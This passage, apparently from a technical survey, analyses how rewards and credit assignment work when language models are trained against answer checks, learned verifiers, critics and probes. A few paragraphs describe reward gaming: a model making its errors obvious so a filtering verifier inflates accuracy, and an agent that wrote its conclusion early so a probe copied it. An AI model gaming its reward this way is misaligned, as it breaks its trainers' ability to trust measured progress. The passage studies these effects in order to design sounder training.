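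Wen and colleagues report that existing methods for training language models with answer checks mostly keep $\lambda$ very close to 1, compared with about 0.95 in earlier training on human preferences. In their own method, they deliberately give up the guarantee by using $\lambda=0$ on problems where the critic has proved accurate.

### Step scores that cancel out

A designer can also leave step scores in the reward and arrange for them to cancel. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced the method, which is called potential-based reward shaping. The designer chooses any function $\Phi$ of the current state, known as a potential, and rewards each step with the change in it, $\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)$. (With discounting, a factor multiplies the first term.)

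If a step's advantage includes all the rewards from that step onwards, the intermediate values cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{j=k}^{K}\big[\Phi(s_{j+1})-\Phi(s_j)\big] = \Phi(s_{K+1}) - \Phi(s_k)$$

If the potential of the finished solution, $\Phi(s_{K+1})$, is zero, only $-\Phi(s_k)$ remains. This term depends only on the prefix, so it is a baseline and adds no bias.

In the three-step example, suppose a PRM supplies the same values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 as potentials. The step rewards are then −0.1, +0.5 and −0.9. The persuasive error gets a bonus of 0.5, but the next step's reward is −0.9, so the total from the second step onwards is −0.4, the same as subtracting a baseline of 0.4.

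This also removes the incentive to pad a solution with extra steps, which Cheng and colleagues' summed scores had created. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual steps around a loop can still earn positive rewards, but no behaviour can raise its total return by going round the loop. The survey adds that, without further assumptions about the task, potential differences are essentially the only step rewards that are sure to preserve the best behaviour.

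The cancellation works only if the potential is zero at the end of the rollout. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this as the only requirement on the potential in tasks of finite length. If the PRM's score of the finished solution stays in the sum, the reward again includes the verifier's judgement of the whole rollout, along with any errors in that judgement.

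The other condition is that every step must receive the later differences as well as its own. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) deliberately drop this condition in *Rewarding Progress*. They reward each step with the change in the probability that a second model, the "prover", would solve the problem, and they add this to the outcome reward. If the prover is the model being trained, the update points in the same direction as with the outcome reward alone. With a different prover, the step rewards change the update because each step gets only its own change in probability.

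That change was deliberate. Training with these step rewards needed 5 to 6 times fewer samples than training on outcomes alone, and accuracy was more than 6% higher. A model can evidently learn faster from a biased update if the bias favours useful steps, but there is no longer any assurance that the scorer's errors will cancel.

*TACO* uses a potential difference as its process signal, but applies it to whole groups and trajectories with GRPO's normalisation rather than to exact individual steps. The paper therefore presents the shaping theorem as an argument that the method is sound, not as an end-to-end guarantee.

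### What the division by the standard deviation changes

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also matters when the terminal check is the only reward. *Where Groups Split* (2026) gives the advantage as $k(r_i - \bar r)$, where $k$ is the same for every rollout in the group. This division changes only the size of $k$, so it never turns a positive advantage into a negative one.

Davis and Recht show that with a right-or-wrong check, GRPO approximately maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, rather than the average of $p$ itself. This function increases with $p$, so a higher chance of passing the check is still always better. But its slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 for a prompt that the model solves half the time and about 4.6 for one that it solves 5% of the time, so the same small increase in $p$ counts about 2.3 times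 as much on the harder prompt. A prompt that the model solves 95% of the time gets the same extra weight.

It is unclear whether this is desirable, and Davis and Recht say they don't know why it would be a good choice. Liu and colleagues consider it a bias and remove the division in their version, Dr. GRPO. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, add a third option, DAPO, which discards groups whose standard deviation is zero.

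Liu and colleagues found a second distortion, unrelated to learned verifiers. The original GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length. Each token in a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens then gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, which favours long wrong answers. A terminal-only reward keeps the verifier's errors out of the update, but it does not remove this length bias, which comes from the update rule. Dr. GRPO also drops this division.

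### The exact guarantee

Suppose the model being trained samples the rollouts, only the terminal check sets the reward, and the baseline does not depend on the token being evaluated. Without GRPO's extra divisions and clipping, the average update is the gradient of the expected terminal reward. With the division by the standard deviation, the average update is approximately the gradient of the rescaled objective above. The learned verifier's errors add no term to the average update in either case.

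This holds on average. A single batch can still reinforce a lucky guess, and a correct rollout contributes nothing if the model never samples it. Davis and Recht stress that no refinement of the policy gradient can make up for missing correct samples. If neither the model nor its developers can produce correct answers, training on correct answers makes no progress.

The guarantee also covers only the rollouts that enter the update. If a learned verifier discards solution A from the group of four before GRPO computes the advantages, A contributes nothing to the update instead of having an advantage of +1, and B's advantage rises from +1 to +1.41. The verifier then influences which correct solutions the model learns from, even though its score never appears in the reward.

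The reward also does not depend on whether the reasoning is sound. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines one indicator for a correct chain of reasoning and another for a correct answer, and sets the reward equal to the second. A solution with two errors that cancel therefore earns as much as a valid one.

Finally, $c$ stands for the result of the terminal check, which may differ from the truth. If the check accepts some wrong answers, everything this section derived about verifier scores also applies to the check. Moya and colleagues prove that this problem cannot be detected from the training record without another source of information about correctness, because the prompts, rollouts, rewards and gradients would be the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong.

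## Verifiers that give feedback during an attempt but do not score it

A learned verifier can help a model by commenting on a draft, which the model revises before the final correctness check grades it. The verifier's feedback is not used to calculate the advantage, so a false objection has no direct effect on the reward and matters only if it changes what the model writes next.

Suppose the model writes a draft $y_0$ for a problem $x$, the verifier returns feedback $f$, and the model writes a revision $y_1$. The probability of the whole rollout is

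$$\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\;V(f\mid x,y_0)\;\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x,y_0,f)$$

The middle factor comes from the verifier. If the verifier is frozen, this factor does not depend on $\theta$ and drops out of the gradient of the log-probability. The update therefore changes only the probabilities of the model's own tokens and, on average, still follows the gradient of final correctness. The task changes slightly, because the model must now reach a right answer while this particular verifier comments on its work. The verifier's mistakes are part of the environment, like outdated pages in search results.

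### Verifier-in-the-loop training

Wu and Raghunathan trained their verifier and then froze it. A model often cannot find the flaw in its own solution, but finds it more easily when it also sees a reference solution. They therefore trained the verifier, which did not see the reference, to reproduce the feedback of a copy that did. They also rewarded it for correct accept-or-reject verdicts.

Qwen3-8B wrote the solutions. It had already been trained with an answer check on hard mathematics problems until it stopped improving. In the new stage, the verifier accepted each draft or rejected it with comments, and the model revised the rejected ones. A rollout ended at the first acceptance or after a fixed number of rounds. The answer check then graded the last version, and the update changed only the model that wrote the solutions.

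The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over two sets of test problems.

| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| With the model's own feedback | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| With the trained verifier's feedback | 31.2 | 43.3 |

The model's first attempts improved even though it wrote them without a verifier. With the trained verifier, first-attempt accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on problems that the original Qwen3-8B solved less than a fifth of the time, and from 10.7% to 14.7% on problems that it had never solved in 32 tries. Ordinary training for the same number of extra steps brought no gain.

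Wu and Raghunathan had not expected first attempts to change much, since the model could have relied on later feedback to fix its errors. They suggest that learning from diagnostic comments teaches more general reasoning skills. Another, simpler reason may be that the final reward also credits the first draft, and revision produces some successes on problems where every first draft fails and the model would learn nothing from ordinary training.

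The model's own feedback, with no reference solutions used at any stage, gave 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on first attempts, so most of that improvement did not need a good verifier. The trained verifier made more difference to the revisions.

An untrained verifier can score those revisions inaccurately. Its scores rose from round to round while accuracy stalled, so repeated revision can raise a wrong answer's score even without training.

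### When acting on feedback pays off

Suppose a model's first answer is right 60% of the time. The verifier flags 70% of the wrong answers, and revision corrects 30% of those. The verifier also flags some right answers, and revision makes half of those wrong.

If the model revises every flagged answer, repairs raise accuracy by 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 8.4 percentage points. Revision also spoils some right answers, and this loss depends on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of right answers that the verifier flags. At a rate of 20%, spoiled answers lower accuracy by 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 6 points, and final accuracy is 62.4%. At 40%, the loss is 12 points and final accuracy is 56.4%, so the model would do better to ignore the verifier. The gain and loss are equal at a false-alarm rate of 28%.

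Training on final correctness can teach the model whether to keep or revise an answer the verifier flags. When the verifier's false-alarm rate is 40%, the final answer is correct 46% of the time if the model keeps the flagged answer and 39% if it revises it, so the update favours keeping it. When the rate is 20%, the figures are 30% and 36%, so the update favours revising.

The model can also learn which objections to ignore. If it ignores half of the false ones and still acts on all the valid ones, a verifier with a 40% false-alarm rate is as useful as one with a 20% rate would be if the model acted on every objection.

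The break-even false-alarm rate also falls as the model improves. With the other rates unchanged, it is only 10.5% when 80% of the model's first answers are right. If fewer than about 30% are right, revising helps even if the verifier flags every right answer, because there are so few right answers to lose. Wu and Raghunathan's hard problems were therefore a favourable setting for feedback.

Their results show that training affects how well a model uses feedback. The original Qwen3-8B gained more from revising than from writing the same number of independent solutions and letting the verifier choose one. Ordinary training on first answers removed this advantage, and verifier-in-the-loop training restored it. These results are weaker evidence that the model had learned to tell false objections from valid ones.

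Final correctness is also a coarse signal for learning this, because it gives zero whether the model abandoned a right answer or was wrong throughout. *ReCrit* (2026) separates these cases. It rewards repairing a wrong answer with a weight of 1.0 and keeping a right one with 0.6, and it penalizes abandoning a right answer under criticism with 1.0 and staying wrong with 0.1. These weights would be risky if the update also trained the first answer, because correcting a wrong first answer gets a larger reward than being right throughout.

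### Feedback only after failure

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback only when all eight rollouts for a problem fail the answer check. GPT-4o reads the failures and writes a comment that names the main mistake and suggests how to fix it, without giving the answer. The model then generates eight new rollouts with this comment at the start of its reasoning. It gets up to two such rounds, and if every rollout still fails, there is no update. The loss skips the comment's tokens, so the model does not learn to write the comment.

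Li and colleagues use ordinary GRPO when only some of the new rollouts are right. When all eight are right, their advantages are zero, so the method uses a separate loss that favours the new solutions over the earlier failures. The two sets of solutions come from different prompts, one with an extra comment, so this loss is not an unbiased policy gradient. The solutions it favours are still those that pass the answer check.

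With no feedback at test time, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 68.4% on eight benchmarks after this training, compared with 61.2% after GRPO. Much of the gain might have come from access to GPT-4o, since a model trained to imitate GPT-4o's output at the same API cost reached 66.2%. But training with feedback from a frozen copy of the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct also beat GRPO, reaching 65.6%.

With feedback from a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy was 61.3%, about the same as with GRPO. The weak feedback used extra compute for almost no benefit, but it did not reduce accuracy below GRPO's, which is the result one would hope for when comments cannot earn reward.

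False alarms cannot occur in this training, because every solution that receives a comment has already failed the check, so the model gets no practice at dismissing them. When Li and colleagues gave the trained model comments based on reversed verdicts at test time, its average score fell from 68.4% to 66.2%. Accurate comments raised it from 68.4% to 72.1%.

In *Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026), the only feedback is a true statement that the last answer was wrong. The model makes up to $K$ attempts and stops when one succeeds. There is no learned verifier, but the question of how much credit a wrong first attempt should get when a later one succeeds also applies to detailed feedback.

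A single final reward gives an incorrect attempt as much credit as the correct one. This credit is correct on average but noisy. Grading each attempt separately reduces the noise but introduces a bias, because the model makes a second attempt only if the first fails.

For example, if the first attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the second succeeds 30% of the time when needed, the overall success rate is 72%. Raising first-attempt accuracy by one point adds only 0.7 points, because the second attempt would have succeeded in 30% of those cases anyway. Grading each attempt separately counts the gain as a full point. Ildiz and colleagues correct this by multiplying the first attempt's advantage by the estimated chance that all later attempts fail, which is 0.7 here.

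On the MATH benchmark, their correction gave the highest success rate within two attempts, mainly by improving second attempts. However, their proof that the correction is unbiased assumes that a later attempt does not depend on the content of earlier ones, and detailed feedback is meant to create that dependence.

### Dependence on one verifier

A model trained with a frozen verifier may adapt to that verifier's tendencies. If most of the verifier's objections about units are false, the model can learn to ignore such objections, which would make its answers less accurate if a later verifier raised valid ones.

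Wu and Raghunathan trained the verifier and the model on the same problems, so the verifier's comments could have contained traces of the reference solutions, and the model could have come to rely on them. This cannot explain the improvement on first attempts, because those used no verifier and the test problems excluded close matches to the training set. Some of the larger gain after 20 rounds could still be specific to the verifier.

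The verifier can also become less useful as the model changes. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) argues that a verifier must give feedback that the particular model can currently act on, and alternates between training the verifier and training the model. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that systems usually use the same language model for writing and criticising. Each update to the model then also changes the verifier, unless the verifier is a frozen copy.

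### When the verifier discards or stops rollouts

Ending a rollout when the verifier accepts a draft does not distort the average update, as long as the terminal check still grades that draft and the update includes it. However, the model then doesn't practise repairing the errors that the verifier overlooks.

Discarding rollouts is more serious, even if the terminal check grades all the others correctly. Let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and $k$ be 1 for a rollout that the verifier keeps, and let the baseline $b$ be the expected accuracy of the kept rollouts. The average update is then

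$$\mathbb{E}\big[k\,(c-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] = \nabla_\theta P(c,k) - b\,\nabla_\theta P(k) = P(k)\,\nabla_\theta P(c\mid k)$$

Here $P(c,k)$ is the probability that a rollout is both correct and kept. The update therefore increases accuracy among the kept rollouts, which is not the same as overall accuracy.

Suppose 50 of 100 rollouts are right, and the verifier keeps all of these and 25 of the wrong ones. Accuracy among the kept rollouts is 67%. Now suppose the model changes so that only 45 are right, but its mistakes become so obvious that the verifier keeps only five wrong rollouts. Accuracy among the kept rollouts rises to 90%, which would count as progress in training.

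Counting discarded rollouts as failures removes the model's incentive to make its mistakes obvious. But a correct solution that the verifier discards gets zero reward, so the verifier's false negatives affect the reward. Another option is to let a random fifth of the flagged rollouts finish and count each one five times. This gives the correct average update, but with more noise.

### Training the verifier on the final answer

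Freezing a verifier also prevents it from improving. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead trains teams of language models, including the verifier, together on the same final result. In its mathematics team, a solver proposes a solution and a verifier approves or rejects it, for at most two rounds. Every step, including the verifier's text, receives the result of the answer check as its reward.

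The next table shows four possible rollouts for one problem.

| First answer | Verifier's first verdict | Final answer | Advantage for that verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Approves | Right | +1 |
| Right | Rejects | Right | +1 |
| Wrong | Approves | Wrong | −1 |
| Wrong | Rejects | Wrong | −1 |

The answer check rewards the final answer correctly, but it does not test the verifier's verdict. If the verifier reports a nonexistent error in a right answer and the solver repeats the answer, the update reinforces the false report as strongly as it would a correct approval. If the verifier finds a real error that the solver cannot fix, the update discourages that correct rejection.

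Over many rollouts, false objections should still become rarer if they often spoil right answers. With the earlier rates, where revision repairs 30% of flagged wrong answers and spoils 50% of flagged right ones, an objection increases the expected reward only if the answer is more than 62.5% likely to be wrong. But if the solver learns to resist false objections, so that they spoil only 5% of right answers, the threshold falls to about 14%, and training favours objecting even to some answers that are very probably right. So when the solver is good at ignoring false objections, training does much less to discourage the verifier from making them.

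The main change in *Dr. MAS* is to normalise advantages separately for the solver and the verifier. This makes training more stable but does not change the signs in the table. With separate Qwen3-4B models in the two roles, the team averaged 61.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.5% for a team trained with plain GRPO and 55.9% for a single model. Joint training can evidently improve final answers despite such coarse credit, but this does not show that the verdicts improved. Feng and colleagues list credit assignment across agents and turns as an unresolved source of instability.

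In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on grade-school problems, kept the solver fixed, and measured the verifier's verdicts directly. When the reward was for a right final answer, the verifier became too conservative, and its feedback led the solver to spoil fewer right answers but fix few wrong ones. When fixing a wrong answer earned 1 and keeping a right one earned only 0.2, the verifier became too aggressive and put more right answers at risk. Each reward made the verifier better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

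To solve this, they first rewarded the verifier only when its verdict on the first answer matched the answer check. They then added a reward for the final answer and kept the verdict reward. The verifier therefore gets no verdict reward for the invented error in the table, but it does get one for the correct rejection, even though the solver failed to fix the problem. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) also found, for web-page generation, that combining the two kinds of reward worked better than using either alone.

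A verifier can give a correct verdict with a wrong explanation, and this problem also affects verifiers of written proofs. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) samples several revisions for each critique and adds a reward based on how many are right. This favours explanations that help the model, but a model that can already solve the problem may succeed whatever the critique contains. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics* is stricter, rewarding feedback only if it identifies a real weakness, the model follows it, and the targeted part improves. For writing tasks with no answer key, judging whether these conditions hold can introduce errors.

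## The learning signal lost, and ways to recover it without a learned judge

A terminal check gives one result for a whole rollout, often a single yes or no for thousands of tokens. Training on that result alone keeps a learned verifier's mistakes out of the update, but it loses learning signal in two ways. A group in which every rollout gets the same result produces no update, and in every other group the helpful and useless tokens of a rollout share one advantage. Several methods reduce these losses while still relying on the terminal check, usually by using more computation.

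### Groups that teach nothing

If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ rollouts in a group succeed or all of them fail is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If the model solves a prompt 2% of the time, the probability that a group's rollouts are all correct or all incorrect is about 0.85 with 8 rollouts and 0.52 with 32. If it solves the prompt half the time, the probability is less than 0.01 even with 8. As many groups are wasted on a prompt with a 98% success rate as on one with a 2% rate, although the model has much less left to learn from the easier prompt.

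In their work on VeriGate, Agrawal and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, given eight rollouts per prompt, earned no reward on 45.6% of the prompts in the MATH training set and 82.9% of those in DAPO-MATH, a harder set. One full pass of GRPO training lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model started at 41.7% and 79.2%, so the larger size helped little.

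As a model improves, it also produces more groups in which every answer is correct, and these give no signal either. Tan and colleagues removed the problems that a reference model never solved, but the share of rollouts with zero advantage still rose from about 40% to 69% while they trained on an answer check. They attribute the rise to groups becoming entirely correct. In the same run, accuracy on OlympiadBench peaked and then fell by about 3 points, which they also attribute to the missing signal. That could explain why accuracy stopped rising, but a zero advantage cannot lower it, so the decline probably has another cause.

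Uniform groups waste rollouts, but they do not push the model in a wrong direction. At a 2% success rate, about one in seven groups of eight rollouts contains a success, and that success gets the large advantage of +2.65 described earlier. The model therefore has to generate about 54 rollouts for each group that provides a learning signal. If the true success rate is zero, no number of rollouts will help, and eight failures are not enough to distinguish a zero success rate from a low one.

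### Larger groups and dynamic sampling

Sampling 32 rollouts instead of 8 raises the chance of a mixed group on the 2% prompt from 15% to 48%, but generation takes four times as much compute. The gain comes only from the extra rollouts, since four separate groups of 8 would have almost exactly the same chance of containing a success. The larger group does compare each success with more failures, so a lone success gets an advantage of +5.57.

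There is little evidence here on group size. Tan and colleagues tried groups of 4 and 8 in their own method, which also ranks the correct answers by quality. Using groups of 4 instead of 8 raised the share of zero-advantage rollouts late in training from 44% to 55% and lowered accuracy on OlympiadBench by about 4 points.

Dynamic sampling, part of the GRPO variant DAPO, discards uniform groups before the update. Filling a batch with mixed groups then requires generating about 1.7 times as many groups as the batch holds if 40% are uniform, and about 3.2 times as many if 69% are.

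The filter is much safer than letting a learned verifier discard rollouts, because it removes only rollouts with zero advantage. It changes the size of the average update but not its direction. Trainers average the loss over all rollouts, so those with zero advantage add nothing to the sum but still count in the divisor. If half the rollouts in a batch have zero advantage, the update is half as large as it would be with the filter.

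Dynamic sampling cannot produce correct answers to problems the model never solves. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DAPO averaged 24.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 24.8% for plain GRPO. DAPO also changes how updates are clipped, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the filter, but it shows no sign of a benefit on problems that are mostly too hard.

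Predicting which groups will be uniform would save the compute needed to generate them. GRESO, another method for mathematics problems, skips prompts whose groups were uniform in earlier passes over the data. A cruder option is to filter the training set once, before training. *TACO* removed every prompt that its starting model solved in all eight attempts. But the rising share of uniform groups in Tan and colleagues' run suggests that a fixed selection goes out of date as the model improves.

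### Stopping a group early

In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) try to recognise a uniform group while the model is still generating it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks in which a rollout can take 30 actions. Generating rollouts took about 95% of the training time. Of 100 groups they collected beforehand, 25 failed entirely, 14 succeeded entirely and 61 were mixed.

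Their rule compares the eight action sequences after ten actions. For each pair, it counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, and divides by the length of the longer one. If the average over all pairs is below 0.12, the trainer stops all eight agents and drops the group, because they are doing nearly the same thing and will probably get the same result.

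The rule would have stopped 21 of the 100 collected groups, 17 of them uniform. It would have missed the other 22 uniform groups, mainly because agents can fail in many different ways. The four mixed groups it would have stopped by mistake all came from one type of task and began with the same drawer-by-drawer search. Such mistakes remove useful signal from particular tasks, so this filter is not quite as harmless as dynamic sampling, but the loss was only about 3% of the total size of the advantages.

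In full training runs with four random seeds, early stopping cut total time by 10.7%. Success on 50 unseen tasks was 44.0% with early stopping and 41.5% without it. This difference was reversed for one seed and is not statistically significant.

Zhai and Wang attribute the possible gain in accuracy to the averaging effect. Early stopping lowered the share of zero-advantage rollouts in the batch from about 40% to 28%, which should make the gradient about 1.20 times as large, and they measured 1.16. This explains the larger gradient convincingly, but it is less convincing as an explanation for better accuracy, because their optimiser, AdamW, rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, which largely cancels a steady increase of this kind. The time saved is better established than the gain in accuracy.

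The method also needs actions that a program can compare before the task is finished. This is difficult in mathematics, where two unfinished solutions may have almost no sentences in common and still be heading toward the same answer.

### One advantage for every token

Even a mixed group gives little information about which steps mattered, because GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a rollout. In the coat example, it penalises the correct first step of the wrong solution ($60) as much as the later error.

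Over many rollouts, this misplaced credit and blame cancel out. The $60 step appears more often in successes than in failures, so training makes it more likely on average, while a detour that doesn't affect the result is pushed up as often as down. This takes longer when rollouts are longer, because every useless step adds noise to the same parameters.

Suppose a rollout has $n$ steps and only one of them affects the result. The update is

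$$A\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_k$$

where $A$ is the shared advantage and $g_k$ is the gradient of the log-probability of step $k$. Each of the other $n-1$ terms is zero on average but still varies from rollout to rollout. If the steps vary about equally, the variance of the sum grows in proportion to $n$, while the average contribution of the decisive step stays the same. Getting an equally clear signal from rollouts of 1,000 steps would therefore take about 100 times as many of them as with rollouts of 10 steps.

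The update also punishes more good steps when solutions are longer. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and one wrong step ruins the answer, a 10-step solution succeeds 90% of the time and a 100-step solution only 37%. In a typical failed 100-step solution, nearly all of the steps are right.

### Sampling continuations from a prefix

The direct way to find out whether a step helped is to have the model finish the solution several times from just before the step and several times from just after it, then compare how often the answers are correct. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a training method for language models. This is easy to do with text because a program can return to any point in a solution by giving the model everything written up to that point.

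From a prefix $s$, the model writes $K$ fresh continuations, and the terminal check grades them. Their average result estimates the model's chance of success from that point:

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k)$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the $k$-th continuation and $R$ is its result. The advantage of a step is $\hat V$ after the step minus $\hat V$ before it, and all tokens in the step share it. The continuations serve only for this estimate, and the update does not train on them.

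In the coat example, suppose four of eight continuations from the start reach $75, and six of eight reach it after the model has computed the $60. The first step's advantage is then 0.75 − 0.5, or +0.25. The second step ends in a wrong answer with a value of 0, so its advantage is 0 − 0.75, or −0.75. The correct first step now gains probability even though its rollout failed.

This is the same formula as with a critic at $\lambda=0$, the setting that reinforced a persuasive error in the earlier example. A critic can repeat the same error every time, whereas estimates from fresh continuations are unbiased for any $K$. Every number comes from the terminal check, so a learned verifier has no influence on the advantages. The estimates are noisy, however: with eight continuations at each end, the gain of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.23, and reducing that to 0.05 would take about 175 at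 each end. Training can tolerate some of this noise because it averages over many rollouts.

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly changed the chance of success, which supports the worry about giving every step equal credit. They tested the method on grade-school and competition mathematics with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. It outperformed both GRPO and PPO, the standard method with a trained critic. Its training iterations were generally slower, but it passed the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the total time.

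That result may not carry over to today's long rollouts. For a 10-step solution, generating eight continuations from every step boundary takes about as many tokens as generating 40 more full solutions, since the average continuation is about half as long as the original. Doubling the number of steps, with each step the same length, would double both the number of continuations and their average length. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) likewise notes that the extra rollouts can require a lot of compute as responses get longer.

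Later methods save computation by testing fewer points. Segment policy optimization (SPO) divides a rollout into larger segments and estimates an advantage for each. PROVER, the method in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), evaluates only one segment of a rollout. A language-model judge compares several rollouts and picks a segment that might have been decisive. The model then samples continuations from both ends of that segment.

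The judge in PROVER selects which segments to measure but doesn't affect the measured values. If it selects an unimportant segment, the continuations will show little change on average, so the main loss is wasted computation. It can still skew training, though more mildly, by repeatedly missing the same kind of useful step.

Prefix sampling helps with uniform groups only if the model can succeed from some prefix. A failed rollout may contain a prefix from which some continuations succeed, which gives a signal where plain GRPO has none. If every continuation also fails, the estimates and their differences are all zero.

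### Probing the answer midway

Measuring how close the model already is to the answer gives an estimate with much less compute. *GRPO-VPS* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a rollout into segments, guided by the points where the model was least certain about its next token. At each boundary, it appends the reference answer and computes the probability that the model assigns to it. This takes only one extra forward pass per rollout because the model does not have to generate any more text.

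If $C_k$ is the probability of the reference answer after segment $k$, the advantage of that segment in rollout $i$ is

$$r_i - \bar r + 1.2\,(C_k - C_{k-1})$$

The first part compares final results in the usual way but does not divide by the standard deviation. The second part rewards a segment for making the right answer more likely.

The probe can outweigh the terminal result. In a group of eight with two correct rollouts, a wrong rollout starts with an advantage of −0.25. If one of its segments raises the probability of the right answer by 0.3, that segment gains 0.36 and its advantage becomes +0.11. If all eight rollouts fail, the probe alone determines the advantages. This recovers both kinds of lost signal, and the answer key is as trustworthy as before, but the method is no longer strictly outcome-gated.

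The probability also differs slightly from the chance of success. A careful setup may be the best way to reach the answer even if the model can't state the answer yet. A lucky early guess raises the probability at once, without any reasoning behind it. And the method needs one known answer in a fixed form, which rules out most programming tasks, where many different programs pass the tests.

With the probe, accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0% under GRPO to 43.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 51.2% to 52.3% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Responses became 11% and 14% shorter, respectively. Wang and colleagues also trained the larger model with GRPO and a PRM, which gave 52.0%. The probe was therefore only 0.3 percentage points more accurate at that size, though it avoided running a second model.

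*TACO* uses probes to measure the value of a single tool call. Its agent answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge part of the picture. One probe makes the agent state a short answer just before the call, and a second does the same after the agent has seen the result and reasoned about it. The answer checker scores each answer +1 if right and −1 if wrong. The value of the call, $\Delta$, is the second score minus the first.

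The routing rule then decides which parts of the rollout receive the advantage from the final answer:

| Answer before the call | Answer after the call | Reasoning before the call | Code and later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Receives it | Receives it |
| Right | Wrong | Excluded | Receives it |
| Right | Right | Receives it | Excluded |
| Wrong | Wrong | Receives it | Excluded |

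If a crop leads an agent from a right answer to a wrong one, the method penalizes only the crop and what followed it. If the agent was right both before and after the crop, the crop gets no credit. If the agent was wrong both times, the method doesn't penalize the crop, so that the agent keeps trying its tools on hard questions.

$\Delta$ also enters a second advantage. The method normalises it within the group and applies it to the whole rollout with a weight of 0.15, except where the call was misleading. Suppose all eight agents in a group end up wrong, but one was right before its call and the other seven were wrong throughout. The seven have the higher $\Delta$, so each gets a second advantage of about +0.38 before weighting, while the misled one gets none. If formatting is equal across the group, the final-answer advantages are all zero, and the update slightly reinforces seven wrong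 rollouts. So although the routing is called outcome-gated, the direction of the update in the full method does not depend only on the final result.

Rewarding the difference between the two probe scores prevents a simple exploit. When the developers rewarded the sum instead, the agent learned to write its conclusion early, where the first probe would copy it. The accuracy reward climbed quickly at first but ended below that of standard GRPO. With the difference, an early right answer raises both scores and so adds no reward. In principle, an agent could gain more reward by withholding the answer until after the call, since being right both before and after it gives a $\Delta$ of zero. The published results show no sign of this, as the trained agent wrote shorter responses and answered faster than comparable agents.

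The full method averaged 72.0% on five image benchmarks. Replacing the difference with the sum lowered the average to 67.5%, and removing the routing lowered it to 70.0%. These benchmark comparisons leave out plain GRPO, so they do not show how much the full method adds to it. The method requires generating two extra short answers per rollout.

### The case for trusting a critic

All of these methods are designed to stay close to the terminal check. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen et al., September 2026) argues that current training sacrifices too much for this. When a rollout may run to 50,000 tokens, finishing every one just to obtain a reward takes a lot of compute, and a single reward provides little information about any part of the rollout. A critic can score an unfinished rollout directly.

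The usual objection to critics is that they are inaccurate. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's critic was barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* separates two easily confused abilities: telling good responses from bad ones, and following how the chance of success changes within one response; the latter is needed to assign credit to individual steps.

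Wen and colleagues accept that critics are often inaccurate, and use theirs only under conditions that make estimation easier. Their method, AC2, returns to a random point in an earlier rollout and has the model write 16 continuations from there. On problems where the critic has not yet proved accurate, these run to the end and get terminal rewards. On the others, each stops after at most 10,000 tokens, and the critic estimates its chance of success. A continuation's advantage is then its estimate minus the average for the 16.

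A problem qualifies for the shorter continuations only if the critic's average error over the last five training steps is below 0.20, its last recorded error on that problem is below 0.18, and the model has solved the problem at least once. The critic receives a correct solution when one is available. At each step, a quarter of the qualifying problems still have their continuations run to the end, so that the critic's error can be measured.

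A 4-billion-parameter model trained with AC2 on about 5,200 olympiad proof problems reached a peak score of 20.57% on 60 other problems, compared with 18.50% for GRPO. AC2 passed GRPO's best score after 90 training steps instead of 120 and used 2.5 times less computation to generate rollouts. Running GRPO from the same kind of saved starting points did much worse for the computation it used, so the starting points alone do not explain the gain.

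The figure of 2.5 excludes the computation for the critic, grading and parameter updates. In the main AC2 run, though, the computation used to generate rollouts correlated strongly with total processor time. When each problem was scored by the best of 16 attempts, AC2 still used its computation more efficiently, but both methods levelled off at about the same score.

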